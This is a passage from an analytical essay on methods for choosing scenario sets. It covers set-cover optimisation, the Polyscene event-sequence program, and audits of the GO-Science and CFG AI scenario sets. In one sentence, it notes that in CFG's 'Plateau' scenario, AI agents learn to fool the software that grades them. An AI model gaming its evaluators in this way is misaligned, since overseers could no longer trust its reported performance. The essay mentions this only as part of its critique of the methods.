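| 121 | 2.33 | turnover 2 |
| 211 | 2.33 | competition 2 |
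| 333 | 2.33 | competition 3 |
| 432 | 2.33 | digitalisation 2 |

The computer then solves this problem:

minimise Σ w(s) × x(s), subject to Σ z(s, a) × x(s) ≥ 1 for every level a

Here x(s) is 1 if the set includes candidate s and 0 if it doesn't, and z(s, a) again records whether s contains level a. The condition makes sure that every level appears. The weight of a candidate is

w(s) = K + K^(1 − q)

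where K is the largest number of levels that any factor has, and q is the rank of the candidate's score, counting up from the lowest. K is 4 here because competition has four levels, and no set smaller than four could show them all. Candidates with a score of 2.33 have rank 1 and weight 5. The weight falls to 4.25 for 433 and 4.0625 for 111. (Seeve and Vilkkumaa print 4.125 for the last figure, a slip that doesn't affect the answer.)

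Every weight is more than 4 and at most 5, so four candidates weigh at most 20 and five weigh more than 20. The smaller set therefore wins. Among sets of four, the second term decides. One member at a given rank adds as much to this term as four members one rank better, so a set with a worse weakest member always loses, however good its other members are.

With only six candidates, though, the weights don't affect the selection. Each of the four candidates that score 2.33 is the only one that includes a particular level, so all four must be in the set, and together they cover every level.

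The weights start to matter when the team widens the pool to 13 by adding seven combinations that score 2. The set 332, 221, 433 and 111 then also covers every level. Its mean score is 2.42, compared with 2.33 for the original set, but its weights add up to 18.08 instead of 17 because 332 and 221 score only 2. It makes some sense to prefer the set whose lowest-scoring scenario scores higher, since one unbelievable scenario can discredit a whole exercise. But scores of 2.33 and 2 differ by only one point on one pair, and two experts could easily disagree by more than that. A team could reasonably look at both sets before choosing.

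The method is fast. In Seeve and Vilkkumaa's tests, a laptop took less than ten seconds to find the most consistent of about 268 million combinations, from 14 factors with four levels each. Once the computer finds a covering set of the minimum size, considering less consistent candidates cannot improve it, apart from possible ties at the cut-off.

However, the guarantee of covering every level applies only to levels that appear in at least one candidate. If a level fits badly with most others, all its combinations may rank too low to enter the candidate pool, and the solution will look complete without it. Such a level could be a mistake, but it could also describe a real break with the present. A team should compare the levels in the pool with its original list before running the optimisation.

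### Finland's emergency planners choose by hand

Seeve and Vilkkumaa describe how Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization worked with the consultancy Capful in 2017 on scenarios for 2030. The organisation is a network of government agencies and other bodies that keeps vital production and infrastructure running in emergencies, including war. A project group of ten people used existing reports and 20 expert interviews to choose the ten developments it thought most uncertain and important, and defined four levels for each. Capful's staff rated the consistency of the 720 pairs of levels, and people from the organisation discussed the ratings and revised some. The computer then kept the 10,000 most consistent of the 1,048,576 combinations.

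According to Seeve and Vilkkumaa, the optimisation could then have found four combinations that together covered all 40 levels. With four scenarios and four levels per factor, each level would have appeared exactly once. Such a set is ideal by three of the four targets, because it covers every level, balances every factor and makes every two scenarios differ on all ten factors. But the level of any one factor would have determined the levels of the other nine, and the set would have shown only 180 of the 720 pairs of levels from different factors.

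The organisation did not use the optimised set because it wanted five scenarios, including some with levels that might not occur in any of the most consistent combinations. The project group instead chose by hand from the map of candidates, which places similar combinations close together and lists the levels of any point the user clicks. *A Structured Method for Identifying and Visualizing Scenarios* (Seeve, 2018) also presents the map as the way to choose the final set. The map's two dimensions captured about 31% of the variation among the candidates, and the third and fifth scenarios differed mainly in ways that the map could not show. The group also let a scenario draw on several levels of the same factor instead of only one.

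The Finnish case therefore shows that a client can use a formal shortlist, but it doesn't test the set cover formula. In informal feedback, participants liked keeping all their factors without first choosing the two most relevant. No comparison group used a different method to choose scenarios for the same problem. Planners in critical industries later used the five scenarios to prepare contingency plans and to identify measures they would need whatever happened.

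Choosing scenarios by hand restores some of the discretion that formal selection removes. Seeve and Vilkkumaa mention that participants may want to include business as usual or the future they most desire. In the Finnish case, however, the client's preferences at least partly improved coverage, since they brought back factor levels that the consistency ranking had excluded.

### Three sets from the same 16 combinations

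The invented example is small enough to apply several targets to the same material. The team starts from the 16 combinations that survived its two exclusion rules, which forbid fast progress with wide access and wide access with cooperation. Of the 30 pairs of levels, 28 remain permitted. These three sets each meet one target with as few scenarios as possible:

| Level coverage | Factor balance | Pairwise coverage |
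|---|---|---|
| slow, wide, weak, rivalry | slow, few, weak, cooperation | slow, wide, weak, rivalry |
| steady, few, strong, cooperation | slow, wide, strong, rivalry | slow, few, strong, cooperation |
| fast, few, weak, rivalry | steady, wide, weak, rivalry | steady, wide, strong, rivalry |
| | steady, wide, strong, rivalry | steady, few, weak, cooperation |
| | fast, few, weak, cooperation | fast, few, weak, rivalry |
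| | fast, few, strong, cooperation | fast, few, strong, cooperation |

Level coverage needs at least three scenarios because pace has three levels. Exact balance needs a number of scenarios divisible by three for pace and by two for the other factors, so the smallest possible set has six. Pairwise coverage also needs at least six, because pace and safety techniques have six permitted pairs of levels and each scenario can show only one.

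| | Level coverage | Factor balance | Pairwise coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Permitted pairs shown, out of 28 | 17 | 24 | 28 |
| Few firms to wide access | 2 to 1 | 3 to 3 | 4 to 2 |
| Average distance between scenarios | 3.00 | 2.60 | 2.53 |
| Pairs of scenarios that differ on only one factor | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The set of three takes little work, and its scenarios are clearly different. But weak safety techniques always appear with rivalry and strong ones with cooperation, so the two factors vary together, just as they did when scenarios were chosen by intuition in the two-axis grid. Level coverage guarantees that every level of each factor appears in the set, but it doesn't control which levels appear together.

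Of the three sets, the balanced set has the most even count of each level, and its average distance is higher than the pairwise set's. However, none of its scenarios combine few firms with rivalry, fast progress with rivalry, steady progress with few firms, or steady progress with cooperation. In four of its 15 pairs of scenarios, the two scenarios differ on only one factor. None of its six scenarios passed the cross-impact balance test in the previous section, while the other two sets each contain two of the three scenarios that did.

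Six scenarios may be too many, given Kosow and Gaßner's practical limit of four or five. Dropping the last scenario from the pairwise set leaves five that cover 26 of the 28 permitted pairs. No set of five can cover more, because at least one level of pace would appear no more than once, so it could be paired with only one level of safety and one of relations. The two lost pairs are fast progress with strong safety techniques and fast progress with cooperation. A government may particularly want to explore these pairs, so the team should choose which ones to give up instead of leaving the choice to a program.

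### Why exact balance conflicts with exclusion

The gaps in the balanced set are not bad luck. Once the team forbids wide access with cooperation, only three arrangements of access and relations remain: wide access with rivalry, few firms with cooperation, and few firms with rivalry. Every scenario has one of these, so

n(few firms, rivalry) = n − n(wide access) − n(cooperation)

Exact balance requires wide access in half the scenarios and cooperation in half. The right-hand side is then n − n/2 − n/2 = 0, so wide access and rivalry must always occur together, and rivalry between states can never appear in a world where only a few firms have the strongest models. The exclusion rule allows rivalry in such a world, and this is an odd future to lose because it resembles the situation in 2026 and most of both endings of *AI 2027*.

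This also affects a third factor, the speed of progress. The other exclusion rule allows fast progress only with few firms, and in a balanced set every scenario with few firms has cooperating states. So every scenario with fast progress also has cooperating states, whatever the size of the set.

Only four of the 8,008 possible sets of six from the team's 16 combinations are exactly balanced. All four include the combination of fast progress, few firms, weak safety techniques and cooperation. The three-factor rule the team considered earlier excludes that combination, so no exactly balanced set will remain if the team adopts it. Two of the four sets of six with full pairwise coverage satisfy the rule, including the one in the table.

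Forbidding two levels from occurring together restricts a balanced set most when both factors are yes-or-no. No scenario can contain both levels, so their shares of the set can add up to at most one. If both factors are yes-or-no, each level needs half the scenarios, and together they fill the set. A level of a three-level factor needs only a third, which leaves a sixth of the set free when the other factor has two levels. CFG's rule forbids a race without automated AI research, so a team that insisted on exact balance would have to show a race in every scenario with automated research.

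It makes more sense to relax the balance than to drop the exclusion rule, because the rule reflects the team's judgement about the world, which shouldn't change just to make the counts tidier. For instance, the team could require every level to appear at least twice in a set of six, which the pairwise set achieves. Anyone who disputes the rule can then see that it caused the four-to-two split in access.

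The pairwise set never combines slow progress, few firms and rivalry, so a plan that fails only when all three occur would pass. The minimum number of scenarios also depends on how finely the team divides each factor. Splitting fast progress into fast and very fast would raise it from six to eight. Pairwise coverage also includes every pair, whether or not it matters to anyone's decision. *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) therefore combines diversity with a search for futures in which a policy fails.

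### One chain of events for every reachable outcome

The methods described so far choose combinations first and leave writing the stories until later. Polyscene, a program by Abdelwahed and colleagues, instead generates sequences of events and keeps one sequence for each outcome they can lead to. It is designed to cover every outcome, so the analyst doesn't set the number of scenarios in advance.

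The analyst first describes the starting situation and lists the events that could happen, with what each event requires and changes. The analyst then specifies what each actor wants, what the organisation worries about, and which factors distinguish one outcome from another. Finally, the analyst sets the maximum number of events in a scenario. The program searches for sequences in which the actors' moves serve their aims, the events connect, and at least one thing the organisation worries about changes. If several sequences end with the same levels of the chosen factors, it keeps only one. It doesn't rank sequences by likelihood.

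Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified oil crisis set in 1972. The two factors that define the outcome are whether the producers' cartel stays united and whether the region is at war. With at most three events per scenario, the program returns two scenarios. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel, and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the importer's economy grows. The program omits a divided cartel during a war because that would need a fourth event. It also omits peace with a united cartel because Shell expected that outcome, and the rules require each scenario to challenge expectations.

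Abdelwahed and colleagues argue that familiar futures gain no advantage in the search, because the program doesn't rank them. This removes one source of favoured-scenario bias. But the budget biases the search toward outcomes only a few events away from the present, which are often less surprising. A larger budget reduces this bias but requires more computing time and memory, and it can't account for events that the analyst left out of the model.

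### Testing Polyscene from a 2021 start

Abdelwahed and colleagues ran the program on two subjects as if it were 1 January 2021, then compared the results with events up to 1 January 2026. One model covered possible wars among China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. These countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2^15 = 32,768 possible outcomes. A script set the starting relations from a week of news data and from tables of alliances, sanctions and other ties. With 65 types of event and a limit of five events, the program found eight outcomes.

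Five pairs of countries were at war in at least one of the eight scenarios. Three of those pairs actually fought: Russia and Ukraine from 2022, Iran and Israel in 2024 and 2025, and Iran and the United States in June 2025. Iran and Ukraine did not fight, nor did Russia and the United States. None of the ten pairs that were at peace in all eight scenarios went to war.

The starting data already classed three of the 15 pairs as hostile and four as tense, and those seven include all three that fought. Listing all seven would have caught every war with four false alarms, compared with two for Polyscene. The search therefore added something, but much less than a comparison with chance suggests, since picking five pairs at random would catch all three wars only about 2% of the time.

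The program did worse at covering combinations of wars. All three wars were under way at once in June 2025, but no scenario includes all three. With five events, no scenario combines the war in Ukraine with another war. With a budget of seven, one scenario combines it with a war between Iran and the United States.

Some of the stories are also strange. In the scenario that ends in war between Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine asks Iran for support against Russia, although the model starts with Iran and Ukraine hostile to each other. The sequence still satisfies every formal rule for plausibility. The program keeps the first sequence it reaches for each outcome, so an analyst who wants a believable story has to inspect that sequence and perhaps look for another.

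The second model covered shipping through the Suez Canal, the Panama Canal, the port of Baltimore and the Strait of Hormuz. Three yes-or-no factors defined the outcome: whether the route was closed, whether ships were taking another way, and whether a manufacturer had stopped a production line. With five events, the program found three outcomes for each route.

| Route | What happened | What the scenarios contained |
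|---|---|---|
| Suez | Ships avoided the Red Sea from December 2023 after attacks | The diversion, but with a blockage as its cause |
| Suez | Tesla, Volvo Cars and others halted European plants in January 2024 | No stopped production line |
| Panama | Drought led Maersk to move one service's cargo by rail in 2024 | A diversion, but by sea and after a blockage |
| Baltimore | A ship destroyed a bridge in March 2024, closing the port | The closure and the diversion |
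| Hormuz | None of the three outcomes | A closure, a diversion, and both together |

Abdelwahed and colleagues count three outcomes that occurred and eight that didn't. They leave out a twelfth, the *Ever Given*'s blockage of the Suez Canal in March 2021, because they had used it to set the model's thresholds.

The hits are weak evidence that the program works. If no production line stops, a route can be disrupted in only three ways (it closes, ships divert, or both), and each set contained all three. Any closure or diversion would therefore have counted as a hit, provided no factory stopped. The factory stoppages were the only real test of the program, and it missed them. Even with a budget of seven events, there are still only three Suez outcomes.

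Hindsight is a further problem, because Abdelwahed and colleagues built the models after the events. To limit its influence, they used starting data only up to the last day of 2020, took the list of shipping events from older research, and set the war model's thresholds on weeks from 2020. But they also chose which countries and routes to model. Someone choosing in January 2021 would probably not have put Baltimore beside Suez, Panama and Hormuz, and a list of six countries that contains Iran, Israel, Russia and Ukraine suits the wars that followed. Knowing what happened could also have influenced the rules for each event without anyone noticing.

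Abdelwahed and colleagues rightly present the comparison as an illustration of what the program would have produced, not as a standalone test. They could easily start a stronger test by publishing a model and its scenarios now, fixing the scoring rules, and asking a few regional experts to write competing sets on the same day.

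## How published AI scenario sets were chosen

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) have both published AI scenarios and described how they chose them. Both began with morphological analysis, and people then chose among the combinations left by the exclusion rules. Neither reports using an algorithm to find a covering or balanced set. Their accounts are detailed enough to estimate how far the exclusion rules narrowed the options, and to check how evenly GO-Science's scenarios cover the factors.

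### Thirteen candidates and a vote

GO-Science prepared its first set quickly, for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. According to GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the team identified 27 uncertainties through workshops and desk research, then grouped them into five factors: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. It gave each factor two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. The team compared each outcome with every other and eliminated combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent. Thirteen remained, and experts voted on them to help choose the five to write up.

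The clustering probably excluded more futures than the filter did. If each of the 27 uncertainties had two outcomes, they would form about 134 million combinations, but clustering forces many of the uncertainties to change together. For example, the "higher use" outcome combines AI embedded in daily life with businesses that tell people when they are using it, a government that asks for the public's views, and positive public sentiment. So none of the 32 combinations describes a world in which people use AI constantly and resent it. GO-Science calls its two-outcome factors an unrealistic simplification, and it restored some of the detail when it wrote the stories. One story, "AI Disrupts the Workforce", includes a strong public backlash.

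Measured by the number of possible sets of five, the vote narrowed the choice more than the filter did. The original 32 combinations can form 201,376 sets of five, and the 13 left after the filter can form 1,287. The filter therefore cut the number of possible sets by a factor of about 156, and the vote cut it by a further factor of 1,287 to reach a single set. The filter was also a series of expert judgements, though these may have been few. Forbidding just four pairs of outcomes, out of a possible 40, can reduce 32 combinations to exactly 13 if the pairs link the five factors in a chain.

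The methodology chapter doesn't list the forbidden pairs or the 13 survivors, so readers who disagree with an exclusion can't find and reverse it, as they can in Johansen's Norwegian study. It also doesn't explain how the vote worked. If experts voted on scenarios individually rather than as a set, the five most popular could easily have resembled one another. GO-Science considered the five "sufficiently diverse and interesting", which is a lower standard than the most diverse five available.

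GO-Science also deliberately left out any future that was largely benign or favourable, a criterion it gives outside its description of the four-stage method. It did this because the scenarios contain no new action by the UK government, so that policymakers can test their own ideas against them, and most of the experts consulted thought that good outcomes would require such action. GO-Science doesn't explain when it removed the favourable futures. If it removed them before the vote, the 13 candidates left out favourable combinations as well as those that didn't make sense.

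### Auditing the 2023 scores

GO-Science scored each finished scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on every factor:

| Scenario | Access | Safety | Capability | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

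If 1 and 2 count as low and 4 and 5 as high, four of the factors are each low in at least one scenario and high in another. The exception is cooperation, which is low in four scenarios and middling in the fifth. GO-Science concludes from the scenarios that problems are harder to manage when countermeasures are not global, and it lists stronger international collaboration among the policies that governments are unlikely to regret. That advice may well be right, but the scenarios can't show how much cooperation would help, because states don't cooperate closely on AI in any of them.

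A less obvious fault in the table is that access and safety always vary together. Both scenarios with open access have weak safety, and all three with controlled access have strong safety, so a department can't separate the effects of the two factors. Several factors in the invented two-axis grid had the same problem. An outsider would need the list of 13 to tell whether the filter ruled out the missing combinations or they reached the shortlist and lost the vote.

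Five factors, each with a high and a low outcome, give 40 possible pairs of outcomes from different factors, and the set shows 24 of them. Eight of the 16 missing pairs include high cooperation. Showing all 40 takes at least six scenarios, but five well-chosen ones could show 38 if no pair were forbidden.

It is unclear from this audit exactly which combinations the experts voted for, because four of the 25 scores are 3, which matches neither of the extremes GO-Science used in its filter. "AI Disappoints", for example, has a 3 for cooperation. It may have been a high-cooperation combination that became less cooperative when someone wrote the story. If so, the set lost its only highly cooperative world after selection.

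### A revised set in 2026

The Government Office for Science says the June 2026 edition used the same methodology as the original set, but it reports the filter and the vote only for the original. For the new edition, it reviewed the old factors and split labour displacement from adoption, which made six. It also rewrote the evidence, redefined the ends of each scale, and tested the drafts in expert workshops and peer review. The extremes of six factors form 64 combinations, but the Office does not report how many passed a filter or give a shortlist.

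An annex matches the new scenarios with their closest predecessors. Four of the five descend from old scenarios. The fifth, "Augmented Growth", filled the place left when the Office merged "Unpredictable Advanced AI" into "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge". The published evidence suggests that the Office revised its old set rather than rerunning the selection, though it doesn't rule out an unreported vote.

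| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores also suggest that the four descendants were revised from their predecessors. The two sets share five factors, under slightly different names, which gives 20 scores to compare. Ten are unchanged, although the scales were redefined, so the same number may no longer describe quite the same world. The annex explains six of the ten changes. In one of these explanations, access in "Slow Burn" rises from 1 to 2, but the scenario's score is 3 in both the web version and the Government Office for Science's PDF.

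Some of the explanations show that the story came before the scores. In the "Knife's Edge" scenario, which is about AI systems that humans may fail to control, the Office lowered the safety score from 4 to 1, partly so that the score would "more accurately reflect the key themes".

The Office merged the two old scenarios because they overlapped, yet their scores were far apart. The differences on all five factors add up to a distance of 11, the second largest among the ten pairs of 2023 scenarios. "Unpredictable Advanced AI" was much closer to "Wild West", at a distance of 5. A program that selected for distance would probably not have merged the pair that the Office did. The Office may have been right, since both scenarios described very capable AI that people could not properly control. If so, the old scores did not reflect what the scenarios were about, and a program that relied on them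 would have produced a set with varied scores but similar scenarios.

The new set covers individual factors better than the old one. Each factor now has at least one high and one low score, and labour displacement takes every value from 1 to 5 exactly once. Across all factors, 24 of the 30 possible scores appear, compared with 16 of 25 in the old set. High cooperation appears only in "Augmented Growth", which also has the highest security score and an economic boom.

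"Augmented Growth" also casts doubt on the reason for leaving favourable futures out in 2023. The 2026 scenarios still assume no intervention by the UK government, yet this one turns out fairly well. In it, dangerous incidents push other countries to agree on safety standards. The team could therefore have included a favourable future without assuming UK intervention, at least if it let other governments act.

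The new set includes 34 of the 60 possible pairs of high and low outcomes for the six factors, or 57%, compared with 60% for the old set. "Take-Off" is the only new scenario in which AI outperforms experts at nearly everything, and it also has the weakest security, the least cooperation and the most displacement. The old set had a scenario that scored 5 for capability and 4 for safety. A department now has no scenario for planning what to do if AI far surpasses human experts and stays under control. Each scenario can show only one level of security, so filling this gap would require adding a sixth scenario or replacing one of the other four with a second scenario of very high capability.

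### Choosing again from the chosen five

Users can narrow a published set further. The Government Office for Science published a case study from the Department of Health and Social Care, which wanted to test its plans against advanced AI. The department assumed high AI capability and kept three scenarios: "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off". It then extended each one further into the future and revised them after interviews with clinicians, regulators, academics and others.

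This removed "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", the two scenarios in which AI progress slows. "Open Frontier" is also the only one of the five with wide access. The remaining three have distribution scores of 3, 1 and 2. The department wanted to know, among other things, whether health services would become locked in to one company's platform and whether Britain should build or buy its AI. "Open Frontier", where many suppliers compete and open models are nearly as good as closed ones, would have made a natural contrast. The department may have cared most about the pressures created by more capable systems. Even so, a set that covers a factor well when it is published may no longer do so once a user chooses the scenarios that seem most relevant.

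### Four rules, 210 combinations

CFG started from the 512 combinations of its nine yes-or-no factors. Its team looked at pairs and triplets of outcomes and dropped those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and CFG lists four of these exclusions. CFG uses "automated AI research" to mean that AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times as fast, and "scalable alignment" to mean a known method for ensuring that AI systems share their developer's goals even when humans can no longer judge the systems' work accurately.

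| Excluded combination | CFG's reason | Combinations that only this rule removes |
|---|---|---|
| No automated AI research, no scalable alignment | Alignment matters less when AI is less capable | 42 |
| A clear front-runner and a narrow American lead over China, without a multilateral agreement | The first two cannot both hold without the third | 30 |
| Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse | Misuse matters more for policy, and the set must stay small | 70 |
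| An escalating race between the United States and China, no automated AI research | AI would not become a high enough security priority | 42 |

The rules apply to separate groups of factors, so the number of surviving combinations can be found by multiplying the number allowed in each group. The first and last rules together allow 5 of the 8 combinations of automated research, alignment and the race. The second rule allows 7 of the 8 combinations of front-runner, American lead and agreement. The third allows 3 of the 4 combinations of open models and misuse safeguards. No rule restricts the ninth factor, whether AI agents are economically useful, so both of its outcomes remain. That leaves 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210 combinations.

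The last column of the table shows how many combinations each rule removes that the other three would keep. The rule about open models has the largest effect. It is also the only rule that CFG expressly justifies on grounds other than the excluded futures being implausible or unimportant, so a count of what the filter achieved should list it separately. The other three rules alone would leave 280 combinations.

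CFG's formula for that rule also conflicts with its text, if the formula is read in the same way as the other three. The text excludes cases where powerful open models spread without large-scale misuse. The formula instead excludes open models combined with a value of 0 for "guardrails against misuse", which CFG defines as guardrails not good enough to prevent large-scale misuse. It therefore removes the misuse cases that the text is meant to keep. The total is 210 either way, but the remaining combinations differ. The published scenarios fit the text, since in one of them a research group strips the safeguards from an open model and hackers then misuse it. CFG also defines the guardrails factor in terms of closed models and biological design tools, so strictly it can't cover what happens with open models.

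CFG's rule about the front-runner also uses inconsistent definitions. The table of factors defines a narrow American lead as less than a year over China, while the explanation of the rule defines it as at least a year. Only the first definition makes sense of the rule, because an American developer that is a year ahead of everyone is also a year ahead of China. Even then, the two outcomes can both occur if the front-runner is Chinese, since the leading American developer would be behind and therefore less than a year ahead. Taken literally, the rule removes every world in which China has a clear lead and no multilateral agreement exists. CFG bases the rule on which companies led AI at the time, an empirical judgement that could become outdated before the scenario does.

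Applied literally, the alignment rule removes worlds where AI has not automated its own research and nobody has solved alignment. That is a fair description of April 2025, when CFG finished its work, and of CFG's published "Plateau" scenario, in which AI agents learn to fool the software that grades them. CFG more likely meant that the state of alignment makes little difference when AI is less capable, so it could treat the solved and unsolved versions as one. Merging the two versions reduces the count by as much as deleting one, but a reader who applies the rule as written would wrongly delete the unsolved version.

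Some strange combinations pass all four of CFG's published rules. In 84 of the 210, AI agents can triple the speed of AI research but can't reliably do ordinary office tasks with more than five steps. Highly specialised research systems might make this possible, but it seems unlikely. In 48, some of which are also among the 84, the United States and China race for a decisive advantage while both belong to a binding agreement that restricts AI development. Excluding both kinds would leave 102 combinations, and CFG may have done this informally.

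The rules also raise the share of combinations that include automated AI research, from half of the original 512 to 168 of the remaining 210, or 80%. This happens because two of the rules apply only when research is not automated, although neither rule was about how likely automation is.

### From 210 combinations to ten endings

CFG's filter and GO-Science's 2023 filter each kept 41% of their combinations. This is far above the 1% to 10% that Ritchey considers normal, partly because these fields have few factors. CFG therefore left a great deal to judgement. Its four rules reduced the number of combinations by a factor of 2.4, and grouping then reduced the remaining 210 to ten narratives, a factor of 21.

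The team grouped the combinations from the top down, looking for clusters that amounted to distinct futures and discussing which were "must-have" scenarios. It then asked whether changing a single factor within a cluster would make a real difference to policymakers. If not, it treated the change as a variation on the same story.

CFG's example is an escalating race in which AI research is automated, the United States has only a small lead and no treaty exists. Under the printed rules, 12 combinations of factor values fit this description. They differ in whether anyone has solved alignment, whether AI agents are economically useful, and how open models and safeguards combine. The team had to decide whether any of those differences deserved a separate scenario. Alignment seems to deserve one, since a race with AI that shares its developer's goals calls for quite different preparations from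 a race with AI that doesn't. A reader can't check how CFG settled the question, because CFG prints an ellipsis where the example should list its factor values.

CFG revised the narratives again after the selection. It consulted 20 experts from academia, civil society and government, and excluded people with direct ties to the AI industry. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict. Some experts thought a long, tense stand-off between several powers was also possible, so CFG wrote both endings. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released competitive open models, CFG also changed an ending of its "Take-off" scenario to include a wider spread of developers.

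These changes may have improved the set more than another exclusion rule would have. Outsiders restored the stand-off, a future that the team's own assumptions had excluded. But the changes also mean that readers can't trace the final stories back to ten of the original combinations. The methodology doesn't list the nine factor values for each ending, so readers can't audit the set as they can audit GO-Science's set from its scores.

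CFG's *The future of AI* presents the result as five scenarios with two endings each. It organises them by two variables, whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether development is centralised or decentralised, even though the selection process began with nine factors because two axes seemed too few. The two variables allow only four combinations, so at least two of the five scenarios must share one. CFG acknowledges that more factors went into the stories, and two axes are easier to explain than nine. But a reader who sees only the two axes could easily think they were the basis of the selection.

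The paired endings save effort but reduce variety, because each pair has the same early history. Both endings of "Plateau" follow the same events until 2027, when the leading company attempts a huge training run. In "A bright winter" the run disappoints, investment falls, and people gradually get used to cheap and useful AI. In "Decentralised mayhem" the run succeeds, and a rival publishes the weights of a similar model. A research group then breaks that model's safeguards, and hackers use the unrestricted versions to attack poorly protected organisations. As with the two endings of *AI 2027*, readers can see how much depends on one event. But because that event changes both capability and misuse, the pair doesn't include a slow start followed by fast progress and effective safeguards.

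CFG chose not to assign likelihoods to its scenarios, but one of its main takeaways is that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely", which is a claim about probability. The claim fits the set, in which even the slowest scenario brings considerable change.

### Expert ratings for 15 million combinations

*Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) describes the risks using 14 factors, including the speed of AI progress, competition between developers and international governance. The factors are based on expert consultations and a review of AI research. They have 47 levels in total, which form 15,116,544 combinations.

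Like GO-Science and CFG, Kilian and colleagues removed inconsistent pairs of levels. They then surveyed experts from the public and private sectors, who rated the levels' impact and likelihood. For each pair of levels, such as a fast take-off combined with the current approach to building AI, they averaged the two levels' ratings. They clustered these pairs to develop their scenarios. The 47 levels form only about a thousand pairs across different factors, so scoring pairs is much easier than scoring 15 million combinations.

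The averages can't show how two levels affect each other, though. For example, if experts give a fast take-off 2 out of 5 for likelihood and strong international governance 4, the pair scores 3 whether a fast take-off would bring governments together or leave them no time to agree. The consistency check removes the pair if the two levels contradict each other, but it doesn't adjust the score when one level makes the other less likely. Seeve and Vilkkumaa avoid this problem by having experts rate how well two levels fit together. Kilian and colleagues' experts rated each level separately, which takes 47 judgements of each kind instead of about a thousand.

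The survey also gives likelihood a formal role, which GO-Science and CFG both tried to avoid. This makes sense for risk analysis, because ranking dangers requires knowing how likely they are as well as how bad they would be. It is less suitable for choosing a varied set, because a future that nobody expects scores poorly unless its impact makes up for it. The field is also organised around what might go wrong, since two of its 14 factors are the overall class of risk and the dominant technical risk.

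None of these exercises reports using cross-impact balance. Homer-Dixon and colleagues used it to model the world in 2040, but information technology is only one of their model's 11 factors, so it can't show how the method would choose among detailed AI futures. A team that wanted to try the method on AI scenarios could start with the 2026 GO-Science edition, which lists how the other factors tend to raise or lower each one. For instance, the Office expects higher capability to encourage adoption and weak cooperation to reduce security. Experts would still have to turn those statements into ratings.

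### Open models that turn out to be safe

GO-Science's two sets and CFG's set all lack a scenario in which powerful AI is both widely available and safe. In GO-Science's 2023 edition, the scenarios with the widest access score 1 and 2 for safety. In its 2026 edition, the only scenario with wide access scores 2 for security. CFG excluded scenarios in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse. The closest match is probably "A bright winter", where open models are cheap, widely used and mostly harmless, but AI has stopped improving quickly.

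The missing future, in which open models are safe, isn't obviously impossible. The Government Office for Science notes that open models make some safety work easier, because outsiders can test them and study how they function. It also expects them to be harder to monitor and easier to strip of safeguards, and these effects may well be stronger. That would justify letting dangerous open-model futures outnumber safe ones, but not leaving out the safe ones entirely, particularly when a government is deciding whether to restrict open models and needs to know what it might lose by doing so.

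The agreement of these three sets on this is weaker evidence than it might seem, because they are not independent. GO-Science produced two of them, and its 2026 edition is largely a revision of its 2023 set. CFG cites the 2023 set in support of its own choice of method, and used the compute forecasts from *AI 2027* as an upper limit for its projections. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, were among the experts who commented on CFG's drafts, as were Hamish Hobbs and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who later advised on or reviewed GO-Science's 2026 edition. Such overlap is natural in a small field, but an assumption that all these experts share could go unquestioned in every review.

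## Whether filtering removes the authors' preferences

Supporters of formal filtering think it can recover futures that like-minded authors and reviewers would all leave out, because it builds combinations from many small judgements that are hard to steer towards a favourite ending. Critics think authors can still reach that ending by choosing the factors, levels, ratings and cut-offs that produce it, and that putting these choices in a table of numbers makes the preference look much more like a method.

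### The case for many small judgements

*Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research* (Lloyd and Schweizer, 2013) gives perhaps the fullest defence. It compares cross-impact balance (CIB) with intuitive logics, and its argument covers only scientific assessments, such as those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), not business or military planning.

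A rater in a CIB exercise judges one link between two levels at a time. To steer the result toward low emissions, a rater would have to work out how an answer about schooling and income will affect it once a computer has added up all the other answers. The computer can scan about ten billion combinations, whereas a two-axis workshop produces four. Lloyd and Schweizer expect the search to find surprising futures that intuition would miss.

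Lloyd and Schweizer also want experts to give their ratings separately. Groups that deliberate until they agree tend to follow people in authority and the most vocal members, and dissenters may withhold contrary evidence. They cite the philosopher Miriam Solomon, who argues that trying harder to be independent doesn't help much, because people don't notice these pressures. But this supports asking experts separately, which a team can do with any method. Participants in a two-axis workshop could write down their preferred axes before anyone speaks, while a CIB team that agrees on its ratings in a group discussion loses this advantage.

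The case for writing down assumptions is stronger. Joseph Alcamo, who first proposed linking written storylines to computer models, admitted that a storyline is hard for other people to reproduce when its writers don't state their assumptions. Readers can challenge the assumptions in a published CIB matrix or in Johansen's table of exclusions.

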